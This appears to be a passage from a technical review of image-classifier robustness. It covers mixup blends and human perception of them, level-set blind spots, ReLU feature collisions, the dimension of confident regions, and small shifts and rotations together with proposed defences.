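In *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*, Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) used PGD to search between images for points where the network's predictions are not smooth, then trained the network on those points. They report consistent gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Because they chose the blends by adversarial search, these results are not evidence that random blends are enough.

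Researchers still use FGSM for such comparisons. *S²-FracMix* (2026) reports an FGSM error of 72.5% for its mixing method, compared with 75.7 to 88.4% for the older methods in its table. Given the earlier results, this advantage could easily disappear under a multi-step attack.

### What people see in a blend

Counting a prediction outside the two source classes as an error assumes that the right answer is one of those classes. Mixup relies on the stronger assumption that the right answer is split between the classes in the same proportion as the images are blended. Two research groups have compared these assumptions with what people see in blended images.

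Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, showed 300 people equal blends of two ImageNet photographs for 100 milliseconds each. Participants typed whatever they recognised, or "none". The researchers then gave blends of the same photographs to VGG19. They counted a photograph as recognised if the network's top five classes for the blend included any of its top five for that photograph alone. They repeated the count with the top two classes.

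| Viewer | One photograph | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.5% | 6.0% | 23.2% |
| VGG19, top five classes | 76.5% | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| VGG19, top two classes | 74.5% | 4.1% | 21.4% |

The most common response to an equal blend was to recognise only one of the photographs. When people and VGG19 each recognised just one, it was the same one 79% of the time. It was usually the photograph with more and stronger edges, a rule that alone predicted 77% of the network's choices and 74% of the human ones. An equal share of the pixels therefore doesn't give two objects an equal chance of recognition. The share of blends with neither photograph recognised depends heavily on the scoring rule. It more than triples when the network's top two classes are counted instead of its top five, and a miss is a stricter measure still because it is based on the top class alone.

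Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) tested the mixup labels directly in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, using blends of CIFAR-10 images. In the first of three studies, 70 people looked at a series of blends of two named classes and picked the one they thought others would most likely call an even mixture. On average they chose the true midpoint, but for 101 of the 249 pairs, the typical choice was off by 15 percentage points or more in at least one version of the task.

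In the second study, 81 people saw a blend, learned which two classes it came from, and estimated the proportions. Their estimates followed an S-shaped curve that changed faster near the middle than mixup assumes. They were least confident at the midpoint, where their average confidence was 0.63, compared with 0.79 for blends with 10% of one image. Some estimates were far from the true mixture. For example, people judged the proportions of one half-bird, half-cat blend to be 99 to 1.

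Neither of these studies allowed a third class, but a small follow-up did. Eight people, who were not told the source classes, each labelled 25 of 100 blends, so two people saw each blend. They named the most likely class with a percentage, could add a second one, and ruled out classes that were definitely absent. The probability they gave to the source classes correlated with the mixing weight at only r = 0.52, so the weight accounts for about 27% of the variation. On average, they put 38.3% of the probability on classes that were in neither image.

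The 38.3% assigned to other classes is not a human miss rate, because a person can give that much to other classes and still rank a source class first. The scoring method also gave some probability to every class the participant had not ruled out, so part of the 38.3% may have gone to classes that nobody named. The images are only 32 pixels wide and can be hard to recognise even before blending, so people might well do better with larger photographs.

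Even so, the results make it hard to call the label "frog" an error just because the source images were a cat and a truck. People also see objects in such blends that are in neither source, so a fair evaluation would check whether they see a frog in that particular blend. This doesn't justify every odd label. For example, people seeing a deer in a blend of a horse and a ship is no reason to accept "frog".

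Labels based on human judgments do not always train networks better than standard mixup labels. Collins and colleagues trained networks on ordinary images plus 2,070 blends, then measured the loss on normal photographs against labels from many people. The loss was 1.65 with standard mixup labels and 1.78 with participants' estimates of the proportions in each blend. It fell to 1.48 when the labels also reflected participants' confidence, with more probability spread over all ten classes when confidence was low. Participants' confidence was apparently more useful to the networks than their estimates of the proportions.

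### Testing without a right answer

A blend can be informative even if nobody knows its correct label. An experimenter can still record how many times the predicted label changes along the line between two images, how much the probabilities change between neighbouring blends, and how confident the network is near the middle. *Neural Expansion* (2026) counts the label changes for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. On some lines between two images of a 6, the predicted label never changes, and on others it changes several times.

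Confidence can distinguish networks that give the same labels. Multiplying every logit in the frog example by 10 leaves the label at each t unchanged. At the midpoint, though, the frog logit becomes 25 and the other two become 20, which raises the probability of "frog" from 45% to 98.7%. People were least confident at the midpoint, so near certainty there is suspicious whichever label the network gives.

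A confident answer on a single blend is weaker evidence of overconfidence, because one object can dominate. A network that gives 99% to "bird" on the blend that people judged to be 99% bird is hardly overconfident. Abrupt changes in a network's output also need careful interpretation, since human estimates change fastest near the middle too. Averages over many pairs are safer, especially when the experimenter compares two networks on the same blends. A mixup-trained network has an advantage in such a comparison because it was trained on exactly this kind of picture. Its low miss rate on blends is therefore little evidence of how it handles other changes to the image, just as a low label change rate after mirroring is little evidence of how a network trained on mirrored photographs handles them.

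The miss measure does not capture all of this behaviour. A network has no misses if it switches from cat to truck and back ten times, or if it outputs "truck" at t = 0.02, where anyone would see a cat.

### Other ways to combine two pictures

Part of the difficulty is that a double exposure doesn't look like a cat, a truck or anything in between. *AlignMix* (Venkataramanan et al., 2021) therefore matches up the parts of two pictures before blending them. Its network reduces each picture to a 4 by 4 grid, with a list of numbers at each of the 16 positions. The method pairs positions with similar numbers, wherever they are in the two grids, and blends the paired lists. A decoder can turn the result back into a picture. For a dog and a penguin, the decoded picture had the dog's texture and the penguin's pose. Without this matching, blending the network's final descriptions of the two pictures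 produced another overlay.

AlignMix is a training method. As a test, it would differ from pixel blending because the blend skips most of the network's layers. Decoding the blend into a picture and feeding that to the network would test every layer, but the result would also depend on the quality of the decoder.

CutMix, another training method, cuts a rectangle out of one photograph and pastes it into the other. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) chooses the regions by how much they matter for recognition. Venkataramanan and colleagues object that this puts two objects in one picture instead of finding something between them. That can be an advantage in a test, because if a cat and a truck both remain easy to recognise, either label is right and "frog" is clearly wrong.

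*Bayes-TrEx* (2020) works in the opposite direction, starting from a desired output, such as equal confidence in 8 and 9, and using an image-generating model to find images that make the classifier give that output. In the images for 8 and 9, the lower loop of the digit generally shrinks to a stroke. In those for T-shirt and trousers, most have short sleeves and two legs, which suggests that the classifier relies on these parts.

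Image generators can now produce intermediate pictures at a much higher resolution. *Sphere Encoder 2* (2026) moves gradually from one ImageNet class to another in 512 by 512 pixel pictures by blending the numbers that specify the class. A classifier test could use such pictures, but a flaw in the generator might then cause an odd label. The pictures also lack an exact mixing weight, because an equal blend of two classes' numbers need not produce a picture that looks halfway between them.

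## Blends that keep the label while the object changes

The label has to change somewhere along the line of blends from a correctly classified photograph of a goose to one of a Scottish terrier. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) found nearly identical lines on which the label stays the same. One line starts at an unaltered photograph of a goose and ends at an image that looks like the terrier photograph. An ordinary ResNet-50 remains confident of "goose" along the whole line, even though the label should change.

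### Moving without changing the confidence

A classifier's level set contains all the images to which the network assigns the same confidence in one class, much as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. The algorithm that finds the lines, Level Set Traversal, is designed to get as close as possible to the terrier while staying near the goose's level set.

Let x be the current picture and Δ the target photograph minus x, so that Δ points straight at the terrier. Let g be the gradient of the loss for "goose", a list of how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. A small step s changes the loss by about g·s, so the confidence stays the same if g·s = 0. The algorithm therefore removes the part of Δ that lies along g and takes a small step along the rest:

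```
c = (g·Δ) / (g·g)
s = η(Δ - c g)
```

For a two-pixel image with Δ = (4, 2) and g = (1, 1), the first line gives c = 6/2 = 3. Subtracting 3g from Δ leaves (1, -1), and g·(1, -1) = 0, as required. With η = 0.01, the step is (0.01, -0.01).

In this example the projection removes most of Δ, because a picture with two pixels has only two directions. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 directions, and the projection removes only one of them at each step.

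The gradient is exact only at x, so a step away from x can still lower the confidence. After each step, the algorithm makes a small correction that raises the confidence again, changing no pixel value by more than about half a grey level. It smooths these corrections by averaging them over successive steps. The algorithm runs for up to 400 steps and stops early if the confidence falls more than 20 percentage points below that of the source photograph.

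The corrections are essential. When Balasubramanian and colleagues switched them off in a test on 500 images, the end points were still about 24 grey levels from their targets (root-mean-square over the pixel values). Corrections of a twentieth of a grey level per step were enough to reduce this to about 2.

With the standard corrections, the distance was 36 grey levels after 100 steps, 13.3 after 200, 4.8 after 300 and 2.0 after 400. If each step closed 1% of the remaining gap, as a plain blend would, the last three figures would be 13.2, 4.8 and 1.8. The projection therefore barely slows the approach, and the end point is nearly a plain blend at t = 0.98 with a faint pattern added.

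### Results on four networks

The main experiment used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs as sources, with five targets from other classes for each. It covered ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, each in an ordinary version and in one made robust by adversarial training. Distances are in grey levels, and confidence is always in the source's class:

| Network | Typical distance to target | Largest pixel difference | Confidence, source | Confidence, average along blends |
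|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 12 | 99% | 96% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 7.4 | 190 | 88% | 93% |
| DeiT-S | 2.8 | 30 | 85% | 94% |
| DeiT-S, robust | 11.7 | 209 | 76% | 73% |

These blends lie on the straight line between the source and the end point, and are not the images along the algorithm's route. Their confidence can exceed the source's because the corrections keep raising it. An average of 96% rules out long stretches of another label on most lines, though some lines could still have a short dip.

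The end points for the two ordinary networks are hard to tell from the targets, but those for the robust DeiT-S contain visible traces of the source. On CIFAR-10, the end points for three robust networks were 28 to 32 grey levels from their targets, compared with 5 for an ordinary network, so we can be less sure that a person would see only the target in the robust networks' end points. Balasubramanian and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye and with similarity measures, and didn't ask a panel of viewers.

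They also classified 66 blends of a source and two of its end points, evenly spaced across the triangle between the three pictures. The average confidence was 56% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 83% for the robust one. They conclude that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to large changes.

That comparison is not quite fair, because the robust network's end points are further from their targets. When the ordinary network's traversal stopped after 200 steps, its end points were 13.3 grey levels from their targets and its triangles averaged 70%. After 300 steps, the distance was 4.8 grey levels and the average was 61%. The robust network's distance was between these two, at 7.4 grey levels, but its average was higher than both, at 83%, so distance does not explain the whole difference.

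### A star with thin arms

The lines from the goose to its end points suggest a star-shaped region, with the goose at the centre and an arm reaching toward each target. The low triangle average for the ordinary ResNet-50 fits this shape, since if the region were convex, the network would label every blend in the triangle "goose". Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that a region may have as many arms as there are images in the other classes, which is a large extrapolation from five targets per source.

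They claim only that the region contains a star-like structure, which is all the evidence supports. Any set of lines that share an endpoint is star-shaped. For the whole region to be star-shaped around this goose picture, unbroken lines would also have to connect it to every other picture labelled "goose", including other photographs of geese. In earlier experiments, such lines often broke.

A plain blend of the two photographs misses the arm by very little. Let S be the source, T the target photograph and E the end point. At the same t, the blend toward E differs from the blend toward T by

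```
[(1 - t)S + tE] - [(1 - t)S + tT] = t(E - T)
```

For the ordinary ResNet-50, E and T are typically 2 grey levels apart, so the two lines are 1 grey level apart at the midpoint and never more than 2. The label stays "goose" along the first line but changes to "terrier" by the end of the second. An experimenter who blends untouched photographs follows the second line, sees the label change as it should, and has no reason to suspect that the first exists. Continuing the first line even slightly past E makes the confidence drop quickly.

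E is an ordinary adversarial example in that a faint change to a terrier photograph has produced the label "goose". It is unusual because the blends between it and the goose photograph also keep that label. Balasubramanian and colleagues used a standard attack to give each of 1,000 photographs the label of another photograph, then blended each pair. ResNet-50 was confident at both ends, but its median confidence fell almost to zero in between. Vrabel and colleagues found similar drops in GoogLeNet. A standard attack only has to succeed on one picture, while Level Set Traversal builds up its pattern over hundreds of intermediate pictures, which probably explains why the pattern also works on the blends.

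Unbroken lines would be no surprise in a linear classifier, whose regions are convex, but these networks are far from linear over such distances.

### Different pictures with the same internal features

Level Set Traversal preserves one number, the confidence in the source class. In *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (NeurIPS 2019), Li, Zhang and Malik looked for pictures that share nearly all the numbers at some layer of a network. Two pictures that match exactly at one layer also match at every later layer, so they receive the same label with the same confidence.

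The cause is that a ReLU erases negative responses. Suppose that three filters respond to two pictures as follows:

```
             before ReLU       after ReLU
picture A    2   -1   -4       2  0  0
picture B    2   -9   -0.5     2  0  0
```

No later layer can distinguish A from B. A picture collides with A when it matches A's positive responses exactly and its other responses are all zero or negative. Each exact match removes at most one dimension from the set of possible inputs. If the layer receives d numbers and k of its responses to A are positive, the colliding inputs form a polytope, a convex body with flat sides, that in general has at least d - k dimensions. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values. Even if a first layer had 256 units and all of them responded positively, at least 528 dimensions would remain, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

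Because the polytope is convex, every blend of colliding inputs also collides. Li, Zhang and Malik found its corners by choosing one silent unit at a time and making its response as negative as possible while holding the others nearly fixed. In a small digit classifier, they started from a picture of something other than a 7 and found five corners of a polytope that collided with a picture of a 7. A person could easily see that the corners were not 7s. The network labelled all 2,000 random blends of these corners "7", with a confidence that rounds to 100%.

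They repeated the search on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs, at its first fully connected layer. The network again gave all 2,000 blends the target's label, with average confidences from 96.3% to 99.6%. The corners were 12 to 24% as far apart as two random photographs, but they looked alike because they differed mainly in fine texture.

The paper built the pictures only from patches of real photographs, 32 pixels wide and drawn from a stock of 37 million, which made the differences between corners easier to see. This addressed a possible objection that a network does no harm by ignoring differences that people can't see either. Starting from a picture of a church, the search found corners that collided with a cleaver. VGG-16 labelled every blend of these corners as a cleaver, with an average confidence of 80%.

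Li and colleagues argue that more training data can't remove the polytopes, because they come from the ReLU and not from particular weights, though training may change their size. But collisions aren't always faults, since a classifier has to discard information and two views of the same church should have similar features. The polytope is a problem only if it also contains pictures of something else.

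### The dimension of a confident region

Arms and polytopes show that a region extends a long way in some directions, but not how many. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, estimated this number by cutting random flat slices through the space of images. Two flat sets usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space. In three-dimensional space, for example, a line usually meets a plane but misses another line. If slices need d dimensions to hit a region in a D-dimensional space, the region behaves like a set of dimension D - d.

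Each slice of image space passed through a training photograph of another class, and an optimiser searched the slice for an image that the network would assign to the chosen class. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach 50% confidence. The regions that the network assigns to each class therefore have an effective dimension above 3,000, out of the 3,072 dimensions of image space.

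A 2026 analysis arrived at similar numbers by another route. It starts from images of random noise and adjusts the pixels until the network confidently assigns each one to, say, "truck". From up to a million such pictures, it calculates the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the pictures spread out in. If λ1, λ2 and so on are the amounts of spread (variances) in perpendicular directions, the ratio is

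```
(λ1 + λ2 + ...)² / (λ1² + λ2² + ...)
```

Three equal spreads of 1 give 9/3 = 3. Spreads of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.44/1.02, or about 1.4.

The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for photographs of one class. For an ImageNet ResNet-50 it was more than 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the paper concludes that networks confidently assign exponentially more images to a concept than people do. It proposes that this causes adversarial examples, because a region that fills so much of the space is close to every photograph.

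In a comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower ratios. The most robust had a ratio of about 250. Some pictures from the robust networks' lowest-dimensional regions were recognisable dogs, horses and deer, whereas those from ordinary networks looked like noise.

Fort and colleagues had found the opposite relation, that networks with higher-dimensional regions coped better with random noise and 15 kinds of image damage. The results may be compatible, because withstanding random damage is different from withstanding the worst change a search can find, and the two methods define dimension differently.

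A more serious doubt is that the participation ratio may mostly describe the noise the adjusted pictures started from, since they had barely moved from it. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate formula for how sample size affects the ratio. For a million images of pure noise, with no network involved, the formula gives 1/(1/1,000,000 + 1/3,072), or about 3,063, at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size. These nearly match the figures reported for ordinary networks.

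A critic's informal check supports the same conclusion. Starting from pictures of a single uniform colour, the critic got a ratio of about 3, which isn't a credible dimension either. The comparison with people is also uneven. People still call a cat photograph "cat" when every pixel has faint noise, so the set of images they give that label has far more than 10 or 20 dimensions. The critic surrounded objects with noise and raised the estimate for recognisable pictures to about 250, the same as for the most robust networks.

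The finding about distance still holds. In ordinary networks, almost any noise image is very close to an image that the network confidently labels "truck", while in the most robust networks the search had to change pixel values by roughly 110 grey levels to reach one. This difference alone could produce the correlation between lower dimension and robust accuracy, because images that have to change more lose more of the noise they started with. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a lower dimension causes robustness.

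### Would a camera ever take such a picture?

An optimiser produced all of these pictures, and a camera probably would not produce one. Level Set Traversal requires the network's gradients and usually 200 to 400 steps. For ordinary networks, its final image is within a few grey levels of a photograph that the network may well classify correctly, and sensor noise is unlikely to reproduce the required pattern. The patch-based collisions do not rely on fine texture, but they still use an optimiser to determine how the patches are combined. None of these experiments estimates how often a network's label stays the same when the object changes in ordinary photographs.

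They do show that high confidence, even along a whole line of blends, is weak evidence that the object is still there. This matters most when engineers train a network to keep its label under every change up to a certain size. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Tramèr and colleagues examined a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of the test digits correctly as long as no pixel changed by more than 40% of the full brightness range. Tramèr and colleagues redrew digits within that limit, which changed what people saw, and the classifier's agreement with human viewers fell to 60%.

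## Small shifts and rotations, from a fixed test to a worst-case search

Moving a photograph by one pixel preserves its correct label for practically every class. An experimenter can apply the same small shift to every photograph and count how often the network's prediction changes, or try many small shifts and rotations on each photograph and look for one that causes an error. A network with a moderate error rate on the first test can fail almost completely on the second.

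### A one-pixel test

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss tested six ready-trained CNNs on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. They made two nearly identical pictures from each photograph, using four protocols:

- **Crop.** Cut a random square out of the photograph and resize it to the network's input size, usually 224 by 224 pixels. Then repeat this with the square moved diagonally by one pixel.
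- **Black border.** Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, and place it at a random position on a black background. Then move it by one pixel.
- **Filled border.** Do the same, but replace the black with averages of nearby pixels from the photograph.
- **Rescaling.** Keep the small photograph where it is on the black background and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

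The top label changed in up to about 30% of cases. These are the label change rates for two of the protocols, with networks from two software packages, PyTorch and Keras:

| Network | Package | Crop | Black border |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

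The black border at least doubled the rate for every network. The two copies of ResNet50 also differ considerably despite sharing an architecture, so the details of training matter too. Near ties between classes probably don't explain most of the changes, because with the black border the probability of the top class moved by 3 to 9 percentage points on average, even counting all the photographs that kept their label.

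Averaging can hide this instability. In *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018) shifted and rotated the test photographs of one class at a time and averaged the probabilities from AlexNet and a ResNet. The averages held steady until the shift or rotation passed a certain size, which depended on the class, so the researchers concluded that the networks are invariant to smaller ones. But as in Sun and Lampert's confidence test, increases in probability for some photographs may have cancelled out decreases for others.

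### Keeping every second response

Because a convolution's output moves along with the picture, a network that moved all its filters one pixel at a time and added up each map at the end would get the same totals after a shift, apart from edge effects. To save computation, most CNNs keep only every second response at several layers, which engineers call subsampling. Suppose that a detector outputs 1 when a wheel is exactly at the centre of its patch and 0 otherwise, and that the network keeps only the even-numbered positions:

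```
                        wheel at position 3    wheel at position 2
all responses           0 0 0 1 0 0 0          0 0 1 0 0 0 0
positions 0, 2, 4, 6    0   0   0   0          0   1   0   0
total kept              0                      1
```

Moving the wheel by one pixel decides whether the later layers receive any sign of it.

Subsampling is harmless if the responses change slowly enough from one position to the next. The Shannon-Nyquist sampling theorem gives the condition: there must be at least two samples for every cycle of the fastest pattern in the signal. With samples two positions apart, a pattern may repeat no more often than every four positions. A single spike contains faster patterns, and subsampling turns these into false slow ones, an effect known as aliasing. (Aliasing also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards.)

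When the condition holds, every response r(x) is a weighted sum of the samples r(x_i), with weights B that depend only on the distance between x and x_i:

```
r(x) = Σ_i B(x - x_i) r(x_i)
```

If we add up both sides over all positions x, the weights for each sample add up to the same constant K, so the total of the responses is K times the total of the samples. A shift leaves the total of the responses unchanged, so it must also leave the total of the samples unchanged.

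In a deep network, the subsampling factors of successive layers multiply. Azulay and Weiss calculated a combined factor of 60 in each direction for InceptionResNetV2, one of their networks, so exact invariance holds for only one shift in 3,600. They also trained separate classifiers on the responses at different depths. For classifiers trained on early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth.

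### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur the signal before discarding samples. Blurring the wheel detector's responses with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 makes the totals match:

```
                        wheel at position 3    wheel at position 2
blurred responses       0 1 4 6 4 1 0          1 4 6 4 1 0 0
positions 0, 2, 4, 6    0   4   4   0          1   6   1   0
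total kept              8                      8
```

Richard Zhang's *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) showed how to combine this with max pooling. Ordinary max pooling in pairs turns the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 0 1, but after a one-pixel shift it gives 1 1 1 1. Zhang instead takes the maximum at every position, blurs the resulting row, and then keeps every second value. The outputs become 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, which are much more alike and have the same total.

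On ImageNet, this raised the share of photographs for which ResNet50 gave the same label at two random positions by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the strength of the blur. Doubling the number of layers raised that share by only 0.6 points. Blurring also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, even though it removes detail.

Azulay and Weiss found that these networks still changed their label about 15% of the time under the black-border protocol. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps that follow the blur. If the next step in the wheel example keeps values above 5 and sets the rest to zero, the totals become 0 and 6, so they differ again. Blurring can't guarantee invariance because whether this happens depends on the network's learned weights.

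Removing all subsampling from a CNN guarantees that its prediction won't change when the image is shifted. On CIFAR-10, a small CNN without subsampling never changed its label after a shift and was about 80% accurate, close to the accuracy of a version with subsampling. For larger images, the extra computation becomes prohibitive.

### Why random crops in training don't solve the problem

Standard training uses random crops, so a network processes most training photographs at many positions. It can reach zero training error by becoming invariant to shifts only for those photographs and similar ones. ImageNet photographs also have limited variety. For example, nearly all the photographs of Tibetan terriers are close-ups with the face in the middle.

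The one-pixel test used tiny photographs with wide black borders, which the networks had never trained on. Azulay and Weiss argue that the test is still valid, because a fully shift-invariant system would give the same output for any picture and its shifted copy. Their results show that CNNs are at most partially invariant, and only for pictures like those in the training set.

They tested this explanation in two ways. When they enlarged the embedded photograph until it nearly filled the frame, the label change rate fell from about 30% to about 10% for the more modern networks. They also returned to the crop protocol, which has no border, and used responses near the end of ResNet50 to measure how closely each picture resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The label change rate was close to zero for the most typical pictures and approached 30% for the least typical.

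The objection is partly right, since unfamiliar borders raise the rate. But an ordinary photograph of a distant dog surrounded by other objects can be just as unfamiliar to the network. Networks tend to be less confident about such photographs, which makes their predicted labels easier to change, though the average change in probability also rose for these photographs.

More augmentation helps mainly on pictures like the ones it adds. CIFAR-10 networks trained on shrunken, shifted pictures with black borders became more stable on such pictures, but Azulay and Weiss saw no sign that the networks had learned shift invariance in general.

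### From one transformation to the worst of many

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, defined a perturbation set and searched it for errors. The set contained every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction, combined with horizontal and vertical shifts of up to roughly 10% of the picture's size. That is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 24 pixels for ImageNet. Black pixels filled the empty corners. The experiment compared four ways of choosing a transformation for each picture:

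- **Random.** Pick one at random.
- **Worst of ten.** Pick ten at random and use the one on which the network does worst.
- **Gradient search.** Start at a random angle and position, then take 200 small steps in whichever direction increases the network's loss fastest.
- **Grid.** Try all combinations of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 in total.

The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training:

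| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Random | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The MNIST network is usually correct when the transformation is random, but the grid search finds an error for almost three quarters of the digits. The grid search finds more errors because it tries many more rotations and shifts on each digit, all from the same range as the random test.

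If every ImageNet photograph had the same 63.4% chance of being classified correctly after each random transformation, only about 1% would be classified correctly after all of ten independent ones (0.634^10). In fact 47.8% were, so some photographs must be much more prone to errors than others. Engstrom and colleagues report that most pictures are misclassified at only a few grid points, while a substantial minority are misclassified at a fifth of them or more.

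Combining shifts and rotations also lowers accuracy more than either does alone. On ImageNet, accuracy was 60.4% with a grid of shifts, 45.0% with a grid of rotations and 31.4% with both together.

Rotating and shifting a picture can push part of the object out of the frame, but this missing content is not the main cause of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues trained new networks on pictures with a black margin wide enough to keep the whole picture visible. Grid accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it was 15.4%, lower than without the margin.

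### Why gradient search did so badly

Following the gradient is the standard way to find damaging changes to individual pixels. For shifts and rotations, it did worse than ten random guesses on all three datasets, and about as well as one random guess on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift for a few pictures and found many small peaks. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if a much higher one is a few degrees away. A network might label a truck correctly at 10 degrees, wrongly at 14 and correctly again at 18, and a search that starts at 8 degrees may never reach 14. On MNIST, the plots also had large flat areas, where there is no slope to follow.

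In earlier work on pixel changes, gradient searches reached peaks of similar height, so the starting point mattered little. A search over rotations and shifts adjusts only three numbers, which may make it harder to get around a low peak. An evaluator who used only the gradient search would report 63% accuracy for the ImageNet network, about twice its accuracy under the grid search.

The grid doesn't find every error either. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) compared the 775-point grid with one of 7,500 points. On CIFAR-10, the finer grid lowered one network's accuracy from 70.4% to 68.3% and another's from 75.9% to 74.6%. The drops are small, but they show that grid accuracy is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy over the whole range.

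### Training and voting against the search

Engstrom and colleagues tried three defences. Ordinary augmentation trains the network on random rotations and shifts from the perturbation set. Worst-of-ten training makes ten random versions of each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss, which takes about six times as long as standard training. Voting leaves the network alone. It classifies several copies of the incoming picture, each shifted by up to 5% and rotated by up to 15 degrees, and outputs the most common label. Their grid accuracies were:

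| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-ten training | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst-of-ten training and voting | 97.0% | 77.3% | 56.5% |
| The same, with a wider range in training | 98.5% | 81.5% | 56.2% |

Random augmentation nearly solved the problem for digits but barely helped on ImageNet, where it also cut accuracy on unchanged photographs from 76.0% to 66.0%. The ImageNet network trained this way scored slightly higher on randomly rotated and shifted photographs (68.6%) than on unchanged ones, probably because it had trained almost entirely on tilted pictures with black corners. Worst-of-ten training did not reduce accuracy on unchanged ImageNet photographs.

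Voting relies on random accuracy being higher than worst-case accuracy. If a network fails at one angle but not at most of the angles around it, turning the picture slightly will usually restore the right label. Voting works poorly when the network hasn't trained on rotated pictures. With standard training, it lowered accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 pictures from 92.6% to 80.4% and also reduced the MNIST network's grid accuracy.

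Accuracy also depended on how the corners were filled. A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations with black corners had a grid accuracy of 59.9% on pictures of that kind, but only 40.6% when Engstrom and colleagues filled the corners by reflecting the picture at its edge. Training on both kinds of filling gave 57.0% with black corners and 52.6% with reflected ones. This is the pattern Azulay and Weiss describe, in which augmentation teaches invariance for a particular kind of picture.

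### Adding a penalty for changed outputs

Augmentation asks only for the right label on each transformed picture. Yang and colleagues also penalise the network when its output for a transformed copy x' differs from its output for the original x:

```
total loss = ordinary loss + λ × difference between outputs for x and x'
```

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the version that did best with worst-of-ten training, the difference is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. On CIFAR-10, this penalty raised grid accuracy from 71.2% to 77.5%, removing 22% of the remaining errors. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it raised grid accuracy from 90.4% to 92.7%. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Yang and colleagues chose λ based on results on the test pictures.

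Gradient search is a weak attack but useful for training, apparently because a training picture only has to be difficult, while an evaluation has to find an error if there is one. One CIFAR-10 network trained on pictures found by gradient search scored 89.9% against the same kind of search but only 69.7% against the grid. Yet the highest grid accuracy in the main comparison, 78.9%, came from training with both gradient search and a penalty.

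Yang and colleagues also tested a CNN with built-in symmetry for 90-degree turns and mirror images. Without rotated training images, its grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 16.9%, since symmetry for 90-degree turns does little to help with a 10-degree turn. With random rotations in training it reached 71.6%, while an ordinary ResNet-32 trained with random rotations and the penalty reached 73.5%.

Another approach, similar in spirit to FoCAL, used a second network to estimate the rotation and shift so that a program could undo them. Undoing them cropped and resampled the picture again, and grid accuracy was only 44.9%. It rose to 83.1% when the program instead subtracted the estimate from the known transformation and applied only the remainder to the original picture, which is available only in an experiment.

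Yang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and transformations that never change the correct label, a classifier can gain worst-case accuracy without losing ordinary accuracy. In experiments, switching from standard training to worst-of-ten training with the penalty raised accuracy on unchanged pictures from 95.5% to 96.1% on SVHN but lowered it from 92.1% to 90.4% on CIFAR-10.

### Designs that handle shifts

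Shifts are simpler to handle than rotations because mainly subsampling and the final layers prevent invariance. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) changes how a network subsamples. The network keeps either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered responses, whichever set is stronger overall, instead of always keeping the even ones. In the wheel example, it keeps the odd positions when the wheel is at 3 and the even positions when it is at 2, so the total is 1 both times. The method gives exact invariance without blurring for circular shifts, in which pixels that leave at one edge return at the opposite edge.

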